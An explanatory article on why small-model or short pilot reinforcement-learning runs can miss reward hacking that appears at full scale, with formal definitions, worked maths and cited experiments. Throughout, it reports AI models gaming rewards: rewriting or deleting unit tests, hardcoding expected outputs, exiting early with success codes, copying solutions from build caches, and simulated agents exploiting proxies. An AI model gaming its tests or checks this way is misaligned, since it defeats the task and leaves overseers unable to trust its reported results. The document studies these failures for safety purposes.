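# False reassurance from reward hacking tests on small models and short training runs

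## What is a pilot run meant to show about a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score rarely captures exactly what the developers want, and models sometimes find ways to raise it without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Full-scale training is expensive, so developers usually test the setup first on a smaller model or in a shorter run. If they see no cheating there, they tend to conclude that the score is sound and the full-scale run can go ahead, but the test supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to.

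### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each thing it might do or write next. A *rollout* is one attempt by the policy at one task, from the prompt to the final score. The *verifier* is the program or model that gives each rollout a numerical score. In each round of training, the policy produces a batch of rollouts, the verifier scores each one, and an update changes the policy's parameters so that whatever the better-scoring rollouts contained becomes more probable. The updated policy then produces the next batch.

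Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models on maths problems this way, with 48 problems in a batch and 16 attempts at each. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The method subtracts the average, 0.25, from every score, so a successful attempt counts for +0.75 and a failed one for −0.25 (a rescaling follows, which changes nothing here). The update then raises the probability of the text in the successful attempts and lowers it for the rest. An attempt that earns 1 counts for +0.75 whether it used careful reasoning, a lucky guess or a trick that fooled the verifier.

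### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of such a trick, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

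In this story, the game score is the *proxy reward*, the number that training optimizes. Racing well is the *true reward*, which is what the designers want. The true reward is usually impractical or impossible to compute during training. Circling in the lagoon, which earned the agent a high score, is an *exploit*, a specific behaviour that earns proxy reward through a flaw in the reward or the environment. *Reward hacking* is the general term for gaining proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true reward, or harms it.

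Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains a pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

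So moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. Their toy case is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true 2), even though it is worth less to the owner, so the reward is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no set of cleaned rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. An incomplete reward can be harmless, and since almost every reward is incomplete, developers have good reason to want a test that separates the harmless ones from the rest.

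In everyday use, "reward hacking" has a looser meaning than the definition. NIST, the US standards institute, refers to "unintended solutions that provide a high reward", and engineers generally count a rollout as a hack if it earned its reward by something other than doing the task, whether or not the policy as a whole got worse.

### When the score comes from a test suite

Much current training of language models uses *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the result, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a maths answer with the known one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the check covers only the final answer, not the steps that led to it, though people often assume that such rewards resist hacking because the check is objective.

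Coding is the clearest example of the problem. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that engineers usually build the training tasks from old bug fixes in public software projects. They restore the project to its state before the fix, give the policy the bug report, and score its work with tests that failed before the real fix and passed after it. The proxy reward is for passing the tests, while the true reward is for fixing the bug correctly. Known hacks include editing or deleting the tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, and making the program exit early with the status code for success.

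In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, reviewed training rollouts from one of its coding models. Although the team had already closed several known loopholes, the model tampered with the tests in 3.7 percent of rollouts and with the scripts that run them in 8.3 percent. Those rollouts passed 47 and 41 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 60 percent for all rollouts. The model found a copy of the solution in only 4.3 percent of rollouts, but 72 percent of those passed.

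The same team compared training with and without a monitor that penalizes shortcuts. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bug-fixing tasks, the model trained without the monitor passed cleanly in 36.5 percent of its attempts and passed after doing something the monitor flags in another 41.4 percent. The pass rate alone would not have shown that more than half of its passes were suspect.

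### Why developers start small

A *pilot run* is a cheaper trial of a training setup, and the *target run* is the full-scale run it is supposed to inform. Teams run pilots to save money. Every score requires a complete attempt, so the policy must write out its whole answer or work through the whole coding task before the verifier can grade it. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on this kind of training, generating these attempts, called rollouts, dominates the cost at scale, well ahead of computing the updates. Rollouts also use hardware inefficiently. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips deliver 5 to 20 percent of their peak arithmetic during reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent during pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

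Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their experiments (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for one hour), enough for about four runs as long as their longest, which took 100,000. They first compared design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, then trained the stable ones for longer, and checked each part of the combined recipe in runs of 16,000 before committing to the longest run.

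Smaller developers and automated systems also start with small runs. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), a system in which language models train other language models, the agent's written instructions include "Start with a small validation run before scaling up". If the small run is usable, the agent is meant to continue with the intended run.

"Smaller" covers several different economies, which developers often combine:

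- The model has fewer parameters. Khatri and colleagues did most of their comparisons on a model with 8 billion, and moved to a much larger one near the end.
- Training stops after fewer steps, meaning fewer updates. Their longest run took 7,400.
- The policy makes fewer rollouts per prompt, say 4 where the target run will have 16.
- There are fewer tasks, or easier ones, often because the small model would fail the hard ones and learn nothing from them.
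- Each attempt has less room. Khatri and colleagues capped the model's reasoning at 12,288 tokens (word fragments) to speed up their experiments, and later raised the cap to 32,768.

A short run of the target model and a long run of a model a tenth of its size are both pilots, but they leave out different things, so there is no reason to expect them to miss the same exploits.

For many engineering questions pilots work well. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), which calls fault-finding on the full-size model "prohibitively expensive", cites two precedents from pretraining: settings that engineers tune on small models carry over to far larger ones, and small models can reproduce the instabilities of large ones. Khatri and colleagues showed something similar for the pass rate in reinforcement learning. They fitted the curve

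$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of compute $C$, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run, and its extension to 100,000 closely matched what happened. With a record like that, it's easy to see why a developer would also trust a pilot on the question of cheating.

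### The inference from a clean pilot

A pilot run is meant to show that a reward is safe to optimize at full scale. People infer this when the proxy reward rises during the pilot, the true reward also rises as far as anyone has measured it, and nobody finds an exploit.

A pilot in which the policy cheats is easy to interpret, since it exposes a flaw that the developer can now fix. A pilot that shows no cheating is harder to interpret, because applying its result to the target run requires assuming that the link between proxy and true reward will hold for the policies that the target run reaches, as it did for those that the pilot reached. Khatri's curve does not support this assumption, because it forecasts the pass rate, which is the proxy, and the pass rate could keep climbing even if the policy learned to cheat halfway through.

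There are also reasons to doubt the premise. Wang and colleagues observe that high proxy reward tends to accompany real quality early in training, but that the two diverge under stronger optimization. Skalse and colleagues similarly describe a typical hacked run, in which both rewards rise at first, then the true reward drops while the proxy keeps rising. A pilot that stops before the drop would produce the same two rising curves as a pilot of a good reward. A pilot on a small model may also miss hacking that would appear in a larger one, since more capable agents sometimes hack where weaker ones did not. However, Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds mixed results on whether more capable agents hack more often overall.

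### Measuring the true reward separately

Even the weaker claim, that proxy and true reward rose together in the pilot, requires a measure of true reward that is separate from the proxy. To test the reward, a developer therefore has to hold back a scoring method. This is easy to get wrong because the usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold back some of the tasks. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems and measured the pass rate on them every 100 steps. That was right for their purpose, and it would reveal a policy that had merely memorized the training problems. But they used the same kind of pass rate on the new problems, so any general flaw in the checking would have inflated the results on both sets.

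*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) runs two evaluators on the same code. A leaky one supplies the reward, and a strict one is used only for auditing. If the leaky pass rate increasingly exceeds the strict one during training, the policy is hacking. The design works because the researchers knew which flaw they were studying and could build an evaluator without it. A developer with a real reward probably has no such evaluator, because anyone who had one that was practical to run on every rollout would train on it.

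In practice, developers have a set of partial substitutes. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld tested several in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems in which an agent can easily cheat by hardcoding the test cases or editing the test files. They measured cheating with held-out unit tests, a language model judge, and a detector for edits to the test files, and checked these methods against human review. The model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, but the held-out tests added very little.

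Held-out tests would miss some exploits. In *Maco-RL* (2026), the policy recovered finished code during training from copies that the environment's builders had left in build folders and package caches. In one early run, it did this in 12.3 percent of the rollouts in one environment, and in 42.8 percent of the rollouts that earned a reward. Code copied from a correct solution will usually pass any fair test of its behaviour, so someone has to look at what the policy did during the rollout to catch the copying.

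The Qwen Team rates expert human review as both faithful to what users want and hard to fool, but notes that it cannot scale to the volume that training produces. A human check on a pilot therefore usually covers a sample of the rollouts, and a report of "no hacking" means that the reviewers recognized none in the rollouts they read.

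## Why can a flawed reward look sound when the optimizer is weak?

A flaw in a reward affects training only when the policy produces behaviour that the flaw rewards, and a pilot run may contain little or none of that behaviour. The exploit may require skill the policy lacks or behaviour it doesn't normally produce, or it may be so rare that no rollout contains it. It may also appear a few times in a run too short to make it common. A larger model mainly changes what the policy can do, while more rollouts and more steps change which behaviours turn up and how much training amplifies them.

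### Proxy and true reward agree on ordinary behaviour

Developers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want across the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a shorter total commute, and the proxy is average speed. As long as the self-driving cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When trained on speed alone, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left everyone on the ramps stuck. People rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on normal driving would not have revealed the problem.

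A rare exploit barely disturbs the correlation between the two rewards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example, in which a model gives one of three outputs:

| Output | Share of rollouts | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's rollouts, the correlation between quality and score is 0.88. A sample without C would show a perfect correlation. Yet C has the highest score, so a policy that fully optimizes the proxy always gives C, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.4. The correlation weights each output by how often it occurs, whereas optimization favors the highest-scoring output, however rare. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) also reports hacking in simulated environments where the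 measured correlation was strongly positive.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes theoretical results on when selecting hard on a proxy helps and when it does harm. These results treat the proxy as the true value plus an error. For the distributions studied, selecting hard keeps helping if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, it first stops helping and then does harm. A pilot gives little evidence about which case applies, because a small sample contains few extremes of either kind.

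### The policy cannot carry out the exploit

A policy can attempt an exploit but execute it badly. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models (3 and 4 billion parameters) on medium and hard programming problems and gave them write access to the function that ran the tests. A solution earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test, so a model could earn the full reward by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

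From the first step, the models tried to rewrite the tests in a large fraction of rollouts. Most of these rewrites contained real checks, which the models' own faulty code then failed. Since this earned little reward, the models turned to honest solving between roughly steps 10 and 25, but they could seldom solve problems this hard. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that cannot fail, and this form of cheating dominated the rest of training. The same pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. In a pilot that stopped at step 20, a developer would have seen cheating attempts give way to honest work, a very reassuring result.

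Problem difficulty also mattered. On easy and medium problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, while the other model, which solved fewer problems, did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner successful hacking began. So a pilot that saves money by using easier tasks can remove the incentive to cheat. But a more capable model that can solve the hard problems also has less to gain from cheating on them.

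*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result of this kind and names it Goldilocks' law. However little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the true reward, some proxy within that limit improves on present performance when a sufficiently weak agent optimizes it. But a sufficiently capable agent optimizing that proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. The theorem treats the execution mechanism in the abstract and does not identify the capability level at which a particular reward becomes dangerous.

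### The policy has not yet tried the exploit

Suppose a policy could carry out an exploit, but does so in only a fraction $p$ of its rollouts. If rollouts are independent, the chance that $N$ of them contain the exploit at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

Suppose $p$ is 1 in a million. A pilot of 50,000 rollouts then has about a 5 percent chance of containing the exploit, while a target run of 10 million has a chance above 99.99 percent. At 768 rollouts per step, the batch size in Khatri's experiments, 50,000 rollouts take about 65 steps. Research runs are often this small. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs to study when hacking takes over, and those runs average about 59,000 rollouts each.

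Measured rates can be very low even when a policy gets help. In April 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported tests of a 20-billion-parameter model on coding problems whose verifiers each had one known flaw. Every problem came with a hint that explained how to exploit the flaw. At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts produced two exploits, of two different kinds. Four other kinds, which were generally more complicated, did not appear at any of the first three checkpoints tested. (The group trained the model on examples of exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, so the later timing says little about reinforcement learning, but the rates at the start come from a nearly untouched model.)

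Most of the early exploits also looked accidental. In 62.5 percent of those at the third checkpoint, the reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". A policy can find a flaw without looking for one, and a reviewer who searches the reasoning for signs of intent would miss these cases.

The formula treats $p$ as a single fixed number, but $p$ varies from task to task and changes as training changes the policy. The sum of $p$ over all the rollouts is what matters, and a pilot can lower that sum by leaving out the few tasks where the exploit is relatively easy to find.

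### Training has not yet made the exploit common

When a rollout contains the exploit, training compares its score with the average for that problem, as in the earlier maths example. GRPO, a common training method, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores, as Deng and colleagues describe. If the exploit is the only success among 16 attempts, its weight is +3.87. If three honest attempts also succeed, its weight falls to +1.73. If all 16 attempts succeed, its weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the policy cannot solve honestly, which fits what Wu and Tang saw.

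*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO with a pass-or-fail verifier raises the success rate above the starting model's. Success here means earning a reward of 1, so the proof also applies to exploits that the verifier accepts.

To see how long this takes, let $p_t$ be the share of rollouts that contain the exploit at step $t$. The odds of the exploit are $p_t/(1-p_t)$. In the simplest idealized case, every update multiplies the odds by the same factor, so their logarithm rises by a constant $c$:

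$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+ct .$$

Solving for the share gives an S-shaped curve,

$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\,e^{-ct}} .$$

The share reaches one half when the log-odds reach zero, after

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

steps. With $p_0$ at 1 in a million and $c=0.05$, that is $13.8/0.05$, or about 276 steps. After 100 steps the odds have grown by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, but the share is still only about 1.5 in 10,000. After 200 steps it is 2.2 percent. The climb from 10 to 90 percent then takes just 88 steps.

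At 768 rollouts per step, the first 100 steps would produce 76,800 rollouts, and about two would contain the exploit. A reviewer reading a few hundred rollouts would almost certainly see nothing wrong, even though the exploit had been growing at full speed since the first step.

The same rule makes the three-output example look good for a long time. Suppose each step multiplies each output's probability by $e$ raised to its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Output A scores much higher than B, and C scores only slightly higher than A, so A takes over first. Average score rises throughout, while average quality climbs from 0.74 to a peak of 0.86 near step 29 and doesn't fall below its starting value until about step 121.

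*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that a real algorithm, natural policy gradient, can behave like the idealized case. The algorithm corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, and its update is exactly this kind of multiplication when the policy has a separate adjustable number for every action. But the result assumes that the algorithm is given the value of every action, including actions the policy never samples, and training on rollouts doesn't provide that information.

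### Plain policy gradient makes the quiet period longer

The ordinary policy gradient reinforces an action in proportion to how often the policy takes it. In a softmax policy, each action has a number called a logit, and the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives the rate at which a logit changes as the action's probability times its advantage, which is the action's reward minus the policy's average reward.

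Suppose there are two options, the exploit with probability $p$ and honest work with probability $1-p$, and the exploit earns $\Delta$ more. The exploit's advantage is then $(1-p)\Delta$ and that of honest work is $-p\Delta$. Multiplying each advantage by its probability gives $p(1-p)\Delta$ for the exploit's logit and $-p(1-p)\Delta$ for the other. The log-odds are the difference between the logits, so (measuring time in units that absorb the learning rate)

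$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=2\Delta\,p(1-p) .$$

In the idealized case the right-hand side was a constant. Here it peaks when the exploit makes up half the rollouts, and at 1 in a million it is 250,000 times smaller than at that peak. Integrating, with $L=\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$, gives a time to reach half of

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{L+\sinh L}{\Delta} .$$

For a rare exploit, the $\sinh$ term dominates and is roughly $1/(2p_0)$, so making the exploit ten times rarer makes the wait about ten times longer, whereas under the idealized rule it adds only 46 steps. The table compares the two rules, with $\Delta$ set to 0.1 so that the plain gradient's top speed is also 0.05 per step.

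| Starting share of the exploit | Steps to half, constant rise | Steps to half, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 92 | 541 |
| 0.1% | 138 | about 5,060 |
| 1 in a million | 276 | about 5 million |

Language model training probably falls between the two columns. GRPO's rescaling gives each rare success more weight, and because a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, an exploit learned on one problem can spread to others.

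Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) offers a rough test. The company, which sells AI training services, asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word, using a different word in each 100-step run. "Forgotten", which the model already used in 7.81 percent of stories, reached half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight", at 1.56 percent, took 18 steps, and "copper", at 0.31 percent, took 45. "Tuesday", at 0.16 percent, was still just short of half at step 100. Under the idealized rule's constant rise, each halving of the starting rate would have added about the same number of steps, but the halving from "copper" to "Tuesday" alone added more than 55. Rare words therefore started more slowly than the rule predicts, though the slowdown was milder than under the plain gradient.

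Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor", meaning that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify. The experiment supports this only for behaviours at least as common as its rarest word, which appeared in about 1 story in 640. A whole run had 12,800 rollouts, at 128 per step, so a one-in-a-million behaviour would have had about a 1 percent chance of appearing even once.

With more than two options, a policy can favour good behaviour for a long time before it switches to the exploit. Mei and Osband use a case with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which can stand for an exploit, good honest work and poor work. The policy starts with probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 percent respectively. It first moves towards the honest work, because it samples that more often than the exploit, and takes more than 7,000 iterations to switch to the exploit. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of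 Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), where the example first appeared, swapping the first two starting probabilities brought the policy close to the highest-reward option within 100 iterations. The reward was the same in both runs, so whether a pilot run exposes a flawed reward could depend entirely on small differences in the initial policy.

Hacking can also feed on itself once it becomes common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, assume a verifier that never rejects a correct answer and training that follows the exact gradient. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. They prove that $q$ grows exactly when

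$$\text{leakage}+q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0 ,$$

where $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_G$ are the directions in parameter space that make hacks and correct answers more likely. The leakage term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers, and it can be negative. While hacks are rare, the second term is close to zero and leakage decides the outcome. If leakage were −0.1 and the squared distance were 1, hacking would shrink whenever it made up less than 10 percent of accepted answers and grow whenever it made up more. (Both quantities shift during training, so the threshold shifts too.) In such a case a pilot could show hacking dying out under a reward that a different starting point would tip the other way.

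Moya and colleagues also prove that the verifier's records look the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct, so telling the two cases apart requires an outside check, however much the verifier logs.

### Almost every proxy is hackable somewhere

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. They prove that if the policy may choose actions at random, with any probabilities, and the true reward is not constant, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable: a constant, which gives training nothing to optimize, and a proxy that ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximize the proxy, or only those that are nearly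 deterministic.

The cleaning robot shows why the condition is so strict. A proxy that counted the attic and the bedroom but ignored the kitchen was harmless as long as the robot either always cleaned a room or always skipped it. The same proxy can do harm once the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean each day. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten gives a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9 per day. Cleaning only the attic, every day, gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward slightly but nearly halves the true reward. When a policy can make small trades of this kind in every direction, if the two rewards disagree at all, some trade will raise one and lower the other.

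For a finite list of policies, by contrast, some useful proxy is always unhackable even though it ranks the policies differently from the true reward. So a proxy can be unhackable across the few policies that a pilot compares but hackable across those that the target run can reach. This explains how a flawed reward can look sound by agreeing with the true reward on ordinary behaviour. It doesn't account for ability, chance or speed, because the theorem shows only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, and training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict".

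### Why true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how training comes to make such a trade. The paper also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and it describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases fastest in a particular direction. The paper assumes training roughly follows steepest ascent on the proxy.

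Optimizing a proxy reward is like walking across a walled field where the proxy increases to the east and the true reward increases to the north-east. Each metre walked east adds 1 unit of proxy and 0.71 of true reward, until the walker reaches a wall that runs south-south-east. The fastest way to keep increasing the proxy is then to follow the wall, but each metre along it adds 0.38 to the proxy and subtracts 0.38 from the true reward.

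In general, if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, true reward must rise at first. It can start to fall only after the path hits a face and turns. The path turns again at each further face, and the chance of a fall increases as optimization continues. You can't tell from the rising curves of a short pilot where the first turn that lowers true reward will be.

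In many runs, true reward never starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues tested about 30,000 combinations of small simulated environments and random reward pairs, and true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of them. They also derived a stopping rule that requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. The rule prevented the fall in every test, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The analysis covers rewards that agree at first and stop agreeing as a run gets longer. It doesn't cover exploits that the policy fails to sample or carry out, because it assumes steepest ascent, which always follows the best direction for the reward being optimized.

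### A correlation that holds only near the behaviour tested

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking requires the proxy to agree with the true reward at first. The two must have a positive correlation $r$ over the situations and actions produced by a base policy, such as human-like driving. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which adopts this definition, calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under Laidlaw's definition, a coding model that cheats on a fifth of its tasks would not count as hacking if it had improved enough on the rest.

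In all five environments tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint lowered the true reward. It fell from −2,280 to −57,380 in the traffic simulator and from −72,600 to −599,000 in an insulin-dosing simulator.

They also prove how much a correlation can guarantee. Measure the gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy in standard deviations, and call them $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$. Then

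$$G_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. The theorem assumes that the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does.

The guarantee is useful when the policy changes modestly. With $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and $\chi^2=1$, true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. But the guarantee provides almost no assurance against a rare exploit that becomes common. If the base policy uses the exploit once in a million rollouts and the new policy uses it in half of them, $\chi^2$ is about 250,000. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the proxy would then have to rise by more than 70 standard deviations before the theorem ruled out a loss of true reward.

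## What did the first controlled experiments on agent capability find?

Before 2022, the evidence on reward hacking was mostly anecdotes like the CoastRunners boat. Pan and colleagues were the first to study systematically how hacking depends on an agent's capability. They chose an environment and a flawed proxy reward, trained a series of policies that differed in one respect, such as network size, and scored each policy with a true reward not used in training. They wanted to see what happens as optimization power grows, which they define as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. That range depends on model size, training steps, and the detail of the agent's actions and observations.

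### Four environments and nine flawed rewards

The traffic environment simulates highways on which the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The policy receives only the position and speed of its own cars and their immediate neighbours. One layout has an on-ramp that merges into a highway, and another has a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

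In the COVID environment, the policy acts as a government facing an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day it receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and it can tighten, relax or keep the social distancing rules, which have five levels. The glucose environment uses an FDA-approved simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, and sets the next dose. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies. The policy plays it from the raw pixels.

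Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for these environments and sorted them into three types. A *misweighting* proxy includes the right considerations but gives one the wrong weight. An *ontological* proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed to represent a lack of congestion. A *scope* proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

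| Environment | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall in larger models? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
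| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalizes health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Same | Ignores political costs | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Survival with smooth movement | Gives smoothness too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Game score | Rewards survival and penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |
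| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell as model size increased for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five the fall was sudden. The five included only one of the four misweighting proxies, but four of the five others. This might mean that leaving a consideration out is more dangerous than giving it the wrong weight, but nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish it.

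### What happened when capability increased

Pan and colleagues mainly varied model size, changing the width and depth of the networks. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. In general, larger models earned more proxy reward but, in the five harmful cases, less true reward.

A larger network isn't always a more capable agent, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in a single environment:

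- They trained a Riverraid policy for more steps on the proxy that gives smoothness too little weight. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, and then true reward fell as training went on.
- In the traffic environment, they rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of some fixed amount. When they made that amount smaller, which gave the policy finer control, proxy reward rose and true reward fell.
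- In the COVID environment, they raised the share of the population that gets tested at random, which gave the policy a more accurate picture of the epidemic. It earned more of the proxy that ignores political costs, and slightly less true reward.

The Riverraid result shows how relying on a single kind of pilot can mislead, because the same proxy looks harmless when model sizes are compared and harmful when training lengths are compared. A pilot that used a smaller model but trained for the full length might have given a fair picture of the target run, whereas one that stopped early would have ended while the proxy and true rewards were both still rising.

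The results on actions and observations suggest that developers who simplify a simulator to save resources may weaken a pilot run without realizing it. Coarser controls or poorer sensors restrict the policies that training can reach.

### The car that stopped on the ramp

The best-known case is the earlier traffic example, where the proxy was average speed. Smaller policies merged the self-driving car from the on-ramp into traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp and never merged.

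An invented example shows how a car that stops on the ramp can raise the proxy, average speed, while making commutes worse. There are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 average 20 metres per second. If it stays put, the highway cars can do 25, and the average over all 21 cars, including the stopped one, is 23.8, which is 19 percent higher. Over a one-kilometre stretch, each car takes 50 seconds with merging, for a total of 1,050. Without merging, the 20 highway cars take 40 seconds each, for a total of 800, so the average commute is worse once the stopped car has waited more than 250 seconds. The stopped car waits for as long as the simulation runs, while the average speed stays high.

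It isn't obvious why only the larger policies found this exploit. Even a very small network could probably represent the rule, which is to brake on a ramp and stay there. If so, the small policies were capable of the exploit, but training led them to merge instead. Comparing sizes doesn't show whether the small policies couldn't represent the exploit or just didn't learn it. The difference matters for a pilot, because if they could represent it, a longer run or a different random start might have brought it out in a small model too.

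### Early lockdowns and expensive insulin

In the COVID environment, the proxy counted public health and the economy but left out politics. The larger model tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before there was a visible surge in infections. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it reduced the true reward, which includes a political cost on the reasoning that people may resent restrictions when they see no clear sign of an outbreak.

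The glucose proxy was a medical measure of the risk that the patient's blood sugar becomes dangerous. The true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient who can't easily afford it. Larger models lowered the risk further but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger models' treatment still cost more overall.

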